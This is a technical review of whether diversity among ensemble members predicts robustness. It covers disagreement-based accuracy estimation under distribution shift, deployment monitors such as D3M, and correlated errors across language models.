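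They compared ordinary disagreement with attribution diversity, which measures whether members rely on different parts of the image. To calculate attribution diversity, they computed how strongly each pixel influences each member's prediction, then added up the variance of these scores across members. If two networks both answer "taxi", one because of the wheels and the other because of the roof sign, they have no disagreement but high attribution diversity. They hoped that members relying on different evidence would be less likely to fail together, as in the mathematical case of two methods for which different inputs are difficult.

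Rosales and colleagues built all 364 possible three-network ensembles from 14 networks of various architectures. They measured disagreement and attribution diversity on clean ImageNet images, then compared both with each ensemble's gain over its best member on a newly collected ImageNet test set and under four corruptions. Disagreement was negatively correlated with the gain. Attribution diversity did better, but the members' average accuracy on clean images was more strongly correlated with the gain than either index. The researchers recommend choosing members by their individual accuracy.

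The capability confound probably explains the result for disagreement. The members' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 75%, and weak members disagree more and lower the ensemble's accuracy below that of its best member. A second set of ensembles supports this explanation. The researchers used an automated search to find 11 networks of similar size and combined them into 165 ensembles of three, whose average member accuracy ranged only from about 76.2% to 76.6%. With accuracy nearly constant, the correlation between disagreement and the gain became strongly positive.

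That is the most encouraging result in the study, but it concerns clean images, so it isn't evidence about robustness. The gains were also tiny, below 0.04% according to the text, although the scale of the accompanying plot runs to half a percentage point.

The 364 ensembles are also far from independent. Each network appears in 78 of them, so one unusually good or bad network can shape the whole correlation. A fair test on unseen ensembles would have to find the relation using some of the networks, then check whether it holds for ensembles built entirely from the others.

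In a separate experiment, Rosales and colleagues tried several ways of training three ResNet50 networks together to make them more robust. Penalties that directly pushed the members' predictions apart did not help. The best method minimised a mixture of the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, and had a clear advantage under three of the four corruptions. Like joint training, this mixture rewards diversity, but only slightly. The reported weight on the ensemble's loss was 0.2, far below the weights near 1 at which Jeffares and colleagues found learner collusion. The result suggests that mildly rewarding diversity can help with corrupted images, but it is not evidence that a diversity index measured in advance can identify the more robust ensemble.

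### Why agreement on familiar data reveals so little

Suppose every training image shows either a red circle or a blue square, and the task is to recognise circles. One network learns to use colour and another shape. Both classify every training image correctly, so they never disagree on those images, but they give opposite answers for a red square.

In a second pair, both networks use colour. On the training images, both pairs have perfect accuracy and a disagreement of 0, so no index based on their answers can distinguish them. If a faulty camera makes everything look red, both networks in the second pair mistake every square for a circle, while the shape network in the first pair is still right.

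*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) made this point with artificial datasets that contain gaps. Two classifiers could agree on all the training points and disagree everywhere in the gaps. Training networks from different random starting weights was not enough to produce this disagreement, because the networks learned essentially the same boundary between the classes.

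*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) deliberately creates networks that agree on a set of familiar data but can disagree elsewhere. It starts from a single trained network, randomly changes one layer, and then adjusts the next layer to cancel the effect on the familiar data. Similarly, D-BAT, a method described in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), trains members to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble with low disagreement on familiar data may therefore disagree widely on unfamiliar data, or not at all.

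Ross and colleagues looked for a measure that could detect the hidden variety. They call two models locally independent if a small change to the input that raises one model's output as fast as possible leaves the other's output unchanged. The direction of fastest increase is the gradient, so the condition can be written with the gradients of the two models, f and g:

1. Move the input x a small distance ε along g's gradient.
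2. The output of f then changes by about ε∇f(x)·∇g(x).
3. This is zero when the two gradients are at right angles.
4. The index is therefore the average of cos² of the angle between them, which is 0 for locally independent models and 1 for models with parallel gradients.

If f depends only on colour and g only on shape, the index is 0. If f instead depends equally on both, the angle is 45 degrees and the index is 0.5. The index needs no labels, and it can distinguish models that give identical answers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes later work that uses the same penalty to find different models that fit the same data.

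The researchers added this index to the training loss as a penalty and tested the resulting ensembles on five small datasets. To create a shift, they trained on the half of the data closest to the centre and tested on points from the outer half. The table gives results for three datasets. The score is the chance that the ensemble ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the number in brackets is the correlation between the members' errors.

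| Training method | Ionosphere | Sonar | SPECTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.87 (1.0) | 0.81 (1.0) | 0.83 (1.0) |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.90 (0.8) | 0.78 (0.5) | 0.81 (0.5) |
| Amended cross-entropy | 0.90 (0.3) | 0.77 (0.6) | 0.72 (0.5) |
| Local independence | 0.96 (0.2) | 0.81 (0.5) | 0.84 (0.4) |

The two methods in the middle rows reward members for making different predictions on the training data. Local independence had the best score on ionosphere, and also on a mushroom dataset (0.96, against 0.92 for different starting weights). It made little or no difference on the other three datasets. The sonar results show that error correlation alone is a poor guide to performance. Local independence halved the correlation there without improving the score, and the other two diversity methods did slightly worse than ensembles whose members made almost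 identical errors. Several of these averages vary a lot between runs, especially on SPECTF, so small differences mean little.

The choice of method also mattered more when data were scarce. When Ross and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from more than a million records, all the methods scored between 0.750 and 0.753. With only 1,000 records, local independence scored 0.711 and different starting weights scored 0.684. In this small-data setting, rewarding different predictions strongly enough produced pairs in which one model always answered 0 and the other always answered 1. Neither model had learned anything, yet their error correlation was −1, the most diverse value possible.

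These experiments do not test the index as a forecast. The researchers measured diversity on data from the shifted half and used data from that half to choose the ensemble size and penalty strength. An operator preparing for an unknown shift could not do either of these things. The researchers also did not hold the members' accuracy fixed.

They do suggest that the gradient index deserves a proper test. In ensembles trained by other methods, the index often came close to the error correlation, which can't be computed without labels. The match was poorer when training had targeted the index. On an electricity dataset without a shift, training for local independence lowered the index to 0.3, but the members' errors still had a correlation of 0.9. As with learner collusion, an index becomes less informative once engineers train for it.

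### Diversity-promoting training against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. A change that misleads one network often misleads similar networks. Researchers hoped that an ensemble of sufficiently different networks would be hard to fool, because a single change would have to work on most of them. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) made an early claim of this kind. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes several training methods based on the idea, including GAL, which tries to reduce the overlap between the members' weak points.

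Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed one of the best-known methods, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. Rewarding members for making different errors would reduce accuracy, so they rewarded differences only in the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. Suppose three members each give the correct class, "dog", a probability of 0.7. The first could divide the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among three others. All three still answer "dog", but a change to the input that pushes the first towards "ship" is less likely to push the others there.

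For two members, ADP's diversity index is 1 − cos² of the angle between their lists of wrong-class probabilities, so it is 1 when the members assign probability to entirely different wrong classes. For more members, it is the squared volume that the lists span. The index has no effect on its own, because the training loss is lowest when each member gives the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the wrong classes. ADP therefore adds a reward for less confident ensemble predictions.

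The table gives results for ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10, including accuracy under one standard attack at two strengths.

| | Ordinary training | Reward for lower confidence only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member, unaltered images | 91.5% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Ensemble, unaltered images | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Ensemble, weaker attack | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| Ensemble, stronger attack | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

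The members became slightly less accurate, but the ensemble improved, and its accuracy under attack rose by about 24 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same attack showed a smaller gain. For example, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.3%.

It is less clear that diversity caused the improvement. Under the stronger attack, about 20 of the 24 points came from rewarding lower confidence, with no explicit reward for diversity. Pang and colleagues reply that this reward also makes the wrong-class probabilities much more diverse. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of less confident predictions.

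More fundamentally, accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack, because a better attack may find damaging changes that the first one missed. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) includes ADP in a re-evaluation of recent defences partly because Pang and colleagues had not tested it against attackers who adapt to the defence without access to its internal workings. This test matters because, if diversity stops harmful changes from carrying over between networks, changes prepared on a substitute model should also fail. Without that evidence, the 2019 figures are not enough to establish how much lasting protection diversity provides. Even in the original experiments, large enough changes made the ADP ensembles wrong almost every time.

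### Diversity before and during a disturbance

When the changes were too large for the ensemble to resist, Pang and colleagues also used the diversity of its predictions on each image to separate altered images from normal ones. Measuring diversity during a disturbance might therefore help detect that the inputs have already changed. Forecasting whether an ensemble will cope with a disturbance is a separate use, which might be possible if diversity is measured beforehand.

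Either a fall or a rise in an ensemble's diversity can be a warning. If high diversity on clean data protects an ensemble, a fall means it has lost some of that protection. A rise can mean that trouble is already in progress, because diversity usually rises on disturbed data. In a mixed-architecture ensemble that Rosales and colleagues examined, an index of how evenly the predictions were spread rose from 0.12 on clean images to 0.37 under the "Lines" corruption for correctly classified images, and from 0.51 to 0.77 for misclassified ones.

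Part of this rise may only repeat what each member's own uncertainty already shows. Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + variance between members

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The ensemble's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and 0.34 is 0.08, which is the variance between members, or the diversity term.

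As expected, this variance was higher on shifted data than on familiar data. But the difference almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. Diversity rose because the shifted data contained more images that each member was unsure about, not because the members diverged more at a given level of uncertainty.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes a case in which disagreement between networks seems to have added information beyond a single network's confidence. Three networks, trained from different random starting points, outlined tumours in 271 brain scans. Under severe artificial distortion, disagreement rose by about 23% for one type and 31% for another, while a single network's confidence barely changed. Accuracy fell only slightly in absolute terms. But as the distortion became more severe,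 disagreement became worse at showing where in the scan the errors were. The percentages also don't show how reliably disagreement separates distorted scans from ordinary ones, which an alarm would have to do.

### The missing test

None of the main studies meets all three conditions for showing that diversity predicts a loss of robustness:

| Study | Members equally accurate? | When was diversity measured? | Index tested on unseen ensembles? |
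|---|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues, 2022 | Roughly, in the mixed ensembles | On familiar and shifted data, but not to rank ensembles | No |
| Rosales and colleagues, 364 ensembles | No | Before, on clean images | No |
| Rosales and colleagues, 165 ensembles | Nearly | On clean images, with no disturbance afterwards | No |
| Ross and colleagues | No | During, on shifted data | No |
| Pang and colleagues | No | As a training target, and during attacks | No |

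*Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks* (Mariet) found that several diversity indices correlate with ensemble loss, though less strongly on data unlike the training data. A correlation with loss on shifted data does not show that diversity is related to how much accuracy an ensemble loses under the shift, because an ensemble that was better to begin with will usually have a lower loss on both the original and the shifted data.

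A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that meets all three conditions. Recent work mostly compares ways of building ensembles. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compares ensembles with more and less varied members on corrupted agricultural images, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines whether a lack of diversity explains why a resource-efficient kind of ensemble does worse than an ordinary one. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) introduces ensembles with adjustable diversity, which could be useful for a controlled test, but its published results on corrupted inputs compare different methods rather than equally accurate ensembles.

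Such comparisons can easily make an effect of accuracy look like an effect of diversity. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) attributes its new method's robustness on corrupted ImageNet images to "structured diversity". Its results for three existing methods show why that is hard to establish. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by 37.1 points from 73.1% for ordinary ensembles, by 38.5 points from 70.3% for LoRA ensembles and by 39.3 points from 68.1% for packed ensembles. Ranking the three by their accuracy under the mildest corruption would therefore have predicted which lost the most.

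## Disagreement as an alarm on unlabelled data

An operator can watch how an ensemble's members respond to new data, even if diversity measured beforehand can't identify which ensemble will perform best on those data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists agreement between models among the ways to predict accuracy without labels. Other methods use a model's confidence or the distance between the new data and the training data.

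Ensemble members that learned different rules tend to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, so a rise in disagreement is the warning sign here. In a collapse, the warning sign is a fall, so an alarm needs both an upper and a lower threshold to detect both problems.

Using both thresholds helps, but the two changes can cancel. Suppose two members sort inputs into two classes and make independent errors. An update then makes them more alike, just as the inputs become harder:

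| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each member | 10% | 30% |
| Both members wrong | 1% | 21% |
| Disagreement | 18% | 18% |

The error triples without any change in disagreement. To tell a change in the data from a change in the members, the operator can also measure disagreement on a fixed set of stored inputs, which doesn't require labels either. A change in the data can't affect that second measurement, so if it changes, the members have changed.

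### When disagreement equals error

If two networks each have an error rate of 34%, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical errors, to 68%, if they are never wrong on the same input. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to 34%. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and compared their answers on test images. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

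| What differed between the training runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Nakkiran and Bansal had already reported this near-equality between disagreement and error for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues showed that it roughly holds even when both networks are trained on the same images, so the operator doesn't need a second labelled dataset. With only 2,000 training images, the error rose to between 50% and 60%, and disagreement still followed it, though less closely.

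The explanation depends on calibration. Imagine all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and take the photographs that a share q of them label "cat" and the rest label "dog". The ensemble is calibrated if a share q of those photographs really do show cats. The proof for two classes then takes three steps:

1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a photograph if one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability 2q(1 − q).
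2. A random network is wrong on a cat with probability 1 − q and on a dog with probability q. Since a share q of the photographs show cats, its error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).
3. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

On average, a network's answer differs from the correct answer as often as it differs from the answer of another randomly chosen network. On many individual images, however, disagreement is well above or below the error.

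Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a particular measure of calibration error. In the experiments above, the gap was 1 to 3 percentage points, while the bound allowed 4 to 10. The theory describes an average over many training runs, so it does not fully explain why the disagreement between a single pair of networks estimates their error so well.

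The proof holds even if the test data differ from the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the test data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Networks trained on one style and tested on another often had roughly equal disagreement and error. But even among networks pre-trained on ImageNet, there were three clear exceptions: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

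### The objection from calibration

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on new data, an operator has to know that the ensemble is calibrated on those data. Checking calibration requires labels, which the operator could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but consider calibration a reasonable assumption when the data have not changed.

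In one of Kirsch and Gal's examples, the disagreement rate is about half the error rate. The ensemble gives class A a probability of 20% and class B a probability of 80%, but A is correct 70% of the time. Two members whose predictions are drawn according to these probabilities disagree on 32% of inputs, while their error rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If A were correct 20% of the time, both rates would be 32%.

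To see whether calibration holds in practice, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement and was worse overall on CINIC-10, so the guarantee is weakest on the inputs where an operator most needs it.

In the same experiment, the correlation between disagreement and error held up better than the guarantee. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal accept this pattern but argue that calibration does not explain it. An alarm based on the correlation could still work, but its reliability would rest on past experiments, with no proof that the pattern holds on a new dataset.

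They also show that the expected disagreement rate equals the error predicted by the ensemble's averaged probabilities. A single network that outputs probabilities can produce the same kind of estimate, so a successful estimate from disagreement does not by itself show that having several different members helped.

### The spread-skill test in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters routinely check whether disagreement among forecasts reliably signals error. They run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions to form an ensemble, then compare its spread (the standard deviation of the members' predictions) with its skill (how close the average forecast comes to the actual weather). If the spread is informative, days with a wide spread should have larger errors on average.

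The ideal relation rests on the same idea as Jiang and colleagues' proof, that the truth behaves like one more member. Suppose M forecasts and the actual temperature all vary independently around the same centre with variance σ². The average forecast then has a variance of σ²/M, so:

- expected squared error of the average forecast = σ²(1 + 1/M)
- expected ambiguity = σ²(1 − 1/M)

With 50 members, the squared error should be about 1.04 times the ambiguity. If the ambiguity is 4, for example, the typical error should be the square root of 4.16, or about 2.04 degrees. A typical error of 3 degrees would mean the spread was too small and the forecasts were overconfident.

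To run the test, forecasters group past forecasts by their spread and compare the typical error in each group with the error expected for that spread. They can learn little from a single day, because an average forecast can be right by luck when its members differ widely and wrong even when they agree.

Forecasters can run this test because they soon observe the weather they predicted. Many operators of machine-learning systems get labels late or only for some inputs, but they could run the same test on whatever labels they have. For both weather ensembles and machine-learning systems, passing the test shows that disagreement has tracked error under past conditions, but does not guarantee that it will do so after a change unlike any in the record.

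### Agreement-on-the-line

A different approach drops the assumption that disagreement equals error, and assumes only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, start from the linear trend, described earlier, between networks' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. They found that where this trend holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement needs no labels on the shifted data, so an operator can use it to find the line:

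1. Take several networks and measure their accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. For each pair, measure the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, once on familiar data and once on shifted data.
3. Convert all percentages with the probit transform, which gives the matching point on a standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, and makes the relation straighter.
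4. Plot each pair's agreement on shifted data against its agreement on familiar data and fit a line. If the points lie far from any line, the method is unlikely to be reliable.
5. Apply the line to a network's transformed accuracy on familiar data and convert the result back into a percentage.

For images with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues' agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on clear images has a transformed accuracy of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.876, which corresponds to 81% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to real accuracies gives 80%, but an operator would not have those accuracies.

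On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 80%, but the line fitted to real accuracies gives 76%. An error in that direction is dangerous for an alarm because it makes the ensemble seem healthier than it is.

A more precise version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others on shifted data. For every pair, it sets up this equation, with all quantities transformed:

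average shifted accuracy = shifted agreement + slope × (average familiar accuracy − familiar agreement)

The left-hand side contains two unknown accuracies. Three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. With more networks, the method finds the best fit.

The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracies in percentage points. It also gives the error of two simpler methods. One treats disagreement as the error rate, and the other, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses only a single network's confidence.

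| Shifted data | ALine-D | Disagreement taken as error | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images) | 1.11 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 3.93 | 5.42 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 (new images) | 2.06 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 3.47 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 2.57 | 1.31 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 0.27 | 8.69 | 2.97 |
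| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from other hospitals) | 5.47 | 6.79 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 7.35 | 12.12 |

In the first seven rows, where the line holds, ALine-D is clearly more accurate than assuming that disagreement equals error. Baek and colleagues report that its error on these datasets is 2% or less, although it is higher on CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2. ALine-D beats ATC by less than half a point on most of these datasets and does worse on two, so comparing many networks is little better than using one network's confidence. But Baek and colleagues found that ATC did worse on inaccurate networks, where ALine-D remained reliable.

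In the last two rows, the points do not form a clear line, and ALine-D is off by about five percentage points on average, which could hide a serious loss of accuracy. Even an average error of one or two percentage points matters if the operator wants an early warning, because a decline may be no larger than that at first.

### Where the line breaks

Baek and colleagues found that the accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks. On the foggy images, linear models, random forests and other older methods fell on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement followed lines with different slopes and intercepts, so estimates based on agreement would have been wrong.

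Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied the question mathematically. They analysed random-features models, two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. The models predict numbers, and disagreement is the average squared difference between two predictions. The result depends on how the two models differ and on how the analyst trains them:

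| Models compared | Relation between disagreement on familiar and shifted data |
|---|---|
| Separate random first layers, more features than training examples, no penalty on large weights | Exact line |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | Approximate line |
| Same random first layer, separate training data | No line |
| Fewer features than training examples | No line |

Where disagreement follows an exact line, that line has the same slope as the line for error, but its intercept can differ. Estimates of error would then be wrong by a constant amount, and no quantity of unlabelled data would reveal the mistake.

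The analysis also shows that when two models share their training data and differ only in their random first layers, their disagreement shrinks towards zero as they get wider, but their error does not. In this setting, the training data alone determine what a very wide model predicts, so the second model makes the same mistakes as the first.

Lee and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on the method's built-in check, which is to trust the line if agreement fits it well. In their tests on corrupted photographs and tissue slides, disagreement followed a line even where error had no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and correct labels, which disagreement can't measure. Baek and colleagues had found that agreement and accuracy either both followed a line or both didn't, but they tested fully trained neural networks. A good fit therefore supports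 the accuracy estimate but does not prove it right.

### When members are too similar for the alarm

Collapse can disable this kind of alarm, which detects a loss of accuracy only if the members agree less on shifted data than on familiar data. Engineers now often build several classifiers by giving copies of one foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data, light additional training (fine-tuning). These classifiers may remain so alike that they keep agreeing when they are wrong.

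*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making models differ: random starting weights in the final layer (the "head"), a different order of training examples, and different subsets of the training data. The table gives the average percentage error of the resulting ALine-D estimates for the image model CLIP and two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

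| What differed | Corrupted images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When networks were trained on data in a different order or on different subsets, they agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data. The agreement line was therefore close to the diagonal, so a network with 90% accuracy on familiar data was estimated to have about 90% accuracy on shifted data, however much accuracy it had really lost. Random starting weights for the head brought the agreement line closer to the accuracy line, but the estimates still had a large average error of 14.6% on corrupted images.

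All three sources of variation worked for networks trained from scratch over many passes through the data. Combining different foundation models also worked on the language tasks. Disagreement therefore works as an alarm only if the members vary enough, and an operator should check that they do on past shifts with known labels before relying on the alarm.

### Detecting a change and detecting harm

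Most of these methods compare only the members' top answers. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.20 but every other class less, both answer "dog" and count as agreeing. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) tested measures that compare all the probabilities, using 19 image classifiers on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

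A measure based on the Hellinger distance (a standard distance between probability distributions) improved error estimates mainly where they were already good. It gave the best estimate for 17 of the 22 types of corruption where agreement closely followed a line. For mild fog on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average error of the estimates from 2.3% to 0.7%. Across all CIFAR-10 corruptions, though, its median error was 10.2%, compared with 8.1% for estimates based on top answers.

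Schirmer and colleagues also found that the lines became weaker as calibration error grew, for every measure they tried. Baek and colleagues' method does not formally require calibration, but in these tests it worked best when the networks were well calibrated. Kirsch and Gal's objection therefore also applies to this method in practice, to some extent.

Detecting that the images have changed is simpler than estimating the effect on accuracy. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

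| Severity of corruption | Disagreement between top answers | Hellinger disagreement | One network's top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 58.2% | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| 5 (most severe) | 79.5% | 83.5% | 82.9% |

When corruption is mild, which is when a warning would be most useful, every method is only slightly better than guessing on a single image. Averaging over many images would help. A single network's confidence does almost as well as the best measure in the table, and better than comparing the networks' top answers, so most of the signal is available without an ensemble.

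A measure that is good at detecting changes in the data may still be poor at estimating error. The measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another way to compare probability distributions, was best at detecting corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but its estimates of error were generally the worst. It evidently responded to differences between images that had little to do with accuracy. An alarm based on it could sound often while the ensemble was working well.

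Results on images may not carry over to other data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out that researchers developed and tested disagreement methods mainly on images and text. In graph data, such as a social network, a model also uses each person's connections, so a change in one part of the network can affect predictions elsewhere. The existing methods do not account for this.

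### Monitors that run after deployment

A deployed monitor has to turn these measurements into repeated decisions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed one called D3M, which is meant to respond to harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. It works in three stages:

1. Engineers train a network whose final layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class. Sampling from this range gives many alternative sets of answers, and the averaged prediction is the model in use.
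2. Before deployment, D3M draws many batches of familiar inputs that were not part of the training data. For each batch, it samples a fixed number of alternative sets and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model in use.
3. After deployment, it computes the same maximum for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the result is above, for example, 95% of the recorded values.

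The maximum matters because the monitor searches for an alternative model that fits the familiar data but gives different answers on the new data. Detectron, an earlier monitor by Ginsberg and colleagues, searches for such alternatives by training additional models. It needs the original training data during monitoring, which may be impractical or, for medical records, against privacy rules. D3M only needs to sample from its existing network.

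Because only the final layer varies, the sampled answers mostly agreed with the model in use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added randomness by drawing each answer according to its predicted probability instead of always taking the most likely class. Part of the resulting disagreement reflects a single network's own uncertainty, so D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) is less a test of ensemble diversity than its name suggests.

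With a threshold at 95% of the recorded values, D3M should raise a false alarm for about 5% of batches if the data have not changed. That sounds low, but it adds up:

| False-alarm rate per batch | Expected false alarms in a year of weekly checks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 41% |

These figures assume that the batches are independent and apply only when the data have not changed. When the data change harmlessly, protection against false alarms depends on further assumptions about the change. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on images, tissue slides, heart-disease data and hospital records. They report low false-alarm rates for harmless changes and detection rates competitive with other methods for harmful ones.

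The hospital task, predicting whether a patient will die within 14 days, shows when such a monitor is worth having. Suppose a hospital admits 20 patients a day and the monitor needs batches of 100, so it can run every five days. If it detects a harmful change in half of the affected batches, it needs two batches on average and raises the alarm after about ten days. The hospital would know the outcomes of the first 100 patients after 19 days, so the alarm comes about nine days earlier. If the monitor detects the change in only a fifth of the batches, the average delay is 25 days, and checking the predictions against real outcomes would be faster.

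Monitors that train models to disagree can't maximise the disagreement rate directly with standard training methods, because it is a count. Engineers maximise a smooth substitute instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that training can maximise the existing substitutes without maximising the increase in disagreement from familiar to new data. A monitor might then miss an alternative model that would have revealed the problem. The researchers propose a substitute without this flaw and report that it gives more accurate estimates.

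Researchers who work on data streams study a similar problem called "concept drift", in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes over time. Minku and Yao studied ensembles that keep learning from labelled examples, and found that less diverse ensembles did better before a drift while more diverse ones did better shortly afterwards. Their method maintains ensembles with different levels of diversity to reduce the effect of a drift, and uses a separate detector to identify when one occurs.

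Mahdi and colleagues used disagreement between two classifiers as the drift signal. They combined it with the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the running average and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If disagreement rises from 10% to 20% of inputs, the total grows by roughly 0.1 per input, so it takes about 50 inputs to reach a threshold of 5 and about 100 to reach a threshold of 10. The higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

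### The blind spot

No threshold helps when members share a wrong answer. Suppose two members each have an error rate of 10% and a disagreement rate of 10%, as Jiang and colleagues' result predicts. A new kind of input then appears and makes up 20% of the total, while nothing changes on the rest. With two classes, the outcome depends on how the members respond to the new inputs:

| Response to the new inputs | Error of each member | Disagreement |
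|---|---|---|
| No new inputs yet | 10% | 10% |
| Each member guesses independently | 18% | 18% |
| Both members give the same wrong answer | 28% | 8% |

If the ensemble members guess, disagreement rises with the error and the alarm works. If they share a wrong answer, the error almost triples while disagreement falls, so an operator who used disagreement to estimate the error would conclude that the system had improved.

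Disagreement can also stay the same while errors increase if the correct answers change but the inputs don't. If a company decides that newsletters now count as spam, its filters will give the same answers as before, so their disagreement can't change. Any index that uses only inputs and predictions has this limitation, including a single model's confidence.

To find shared errors, an operator has to label some of the inputs on which the members agree. In the last row of the table, both members are wrong on 24% of all inputs and agree on 92%, so about 26 out of every 100 agreed answers are wrong, up from about 6 before the new inputs appeared. Labelling a random sample of 100 agreed answers would probably reveal the difference. Labelling only the inputs with the most disagreement would miss these errors, though it is a sensible way to choose new training examples. The share of labelling effort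 that should go to agreed answers depends on how often the members make the same mistakes, and language models do so often enough to matter.

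## Shared errors across language models

Labelling some of the answers on which ensemble members agree is worth the effort only if the members are often wrong together. Researchers can measure how often language models are wrong together on a large scale, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two such leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They left out right answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

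| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option (average pair) | Same wrong option if models picked at random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. If two models had average accuracy and came from different companies, their deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

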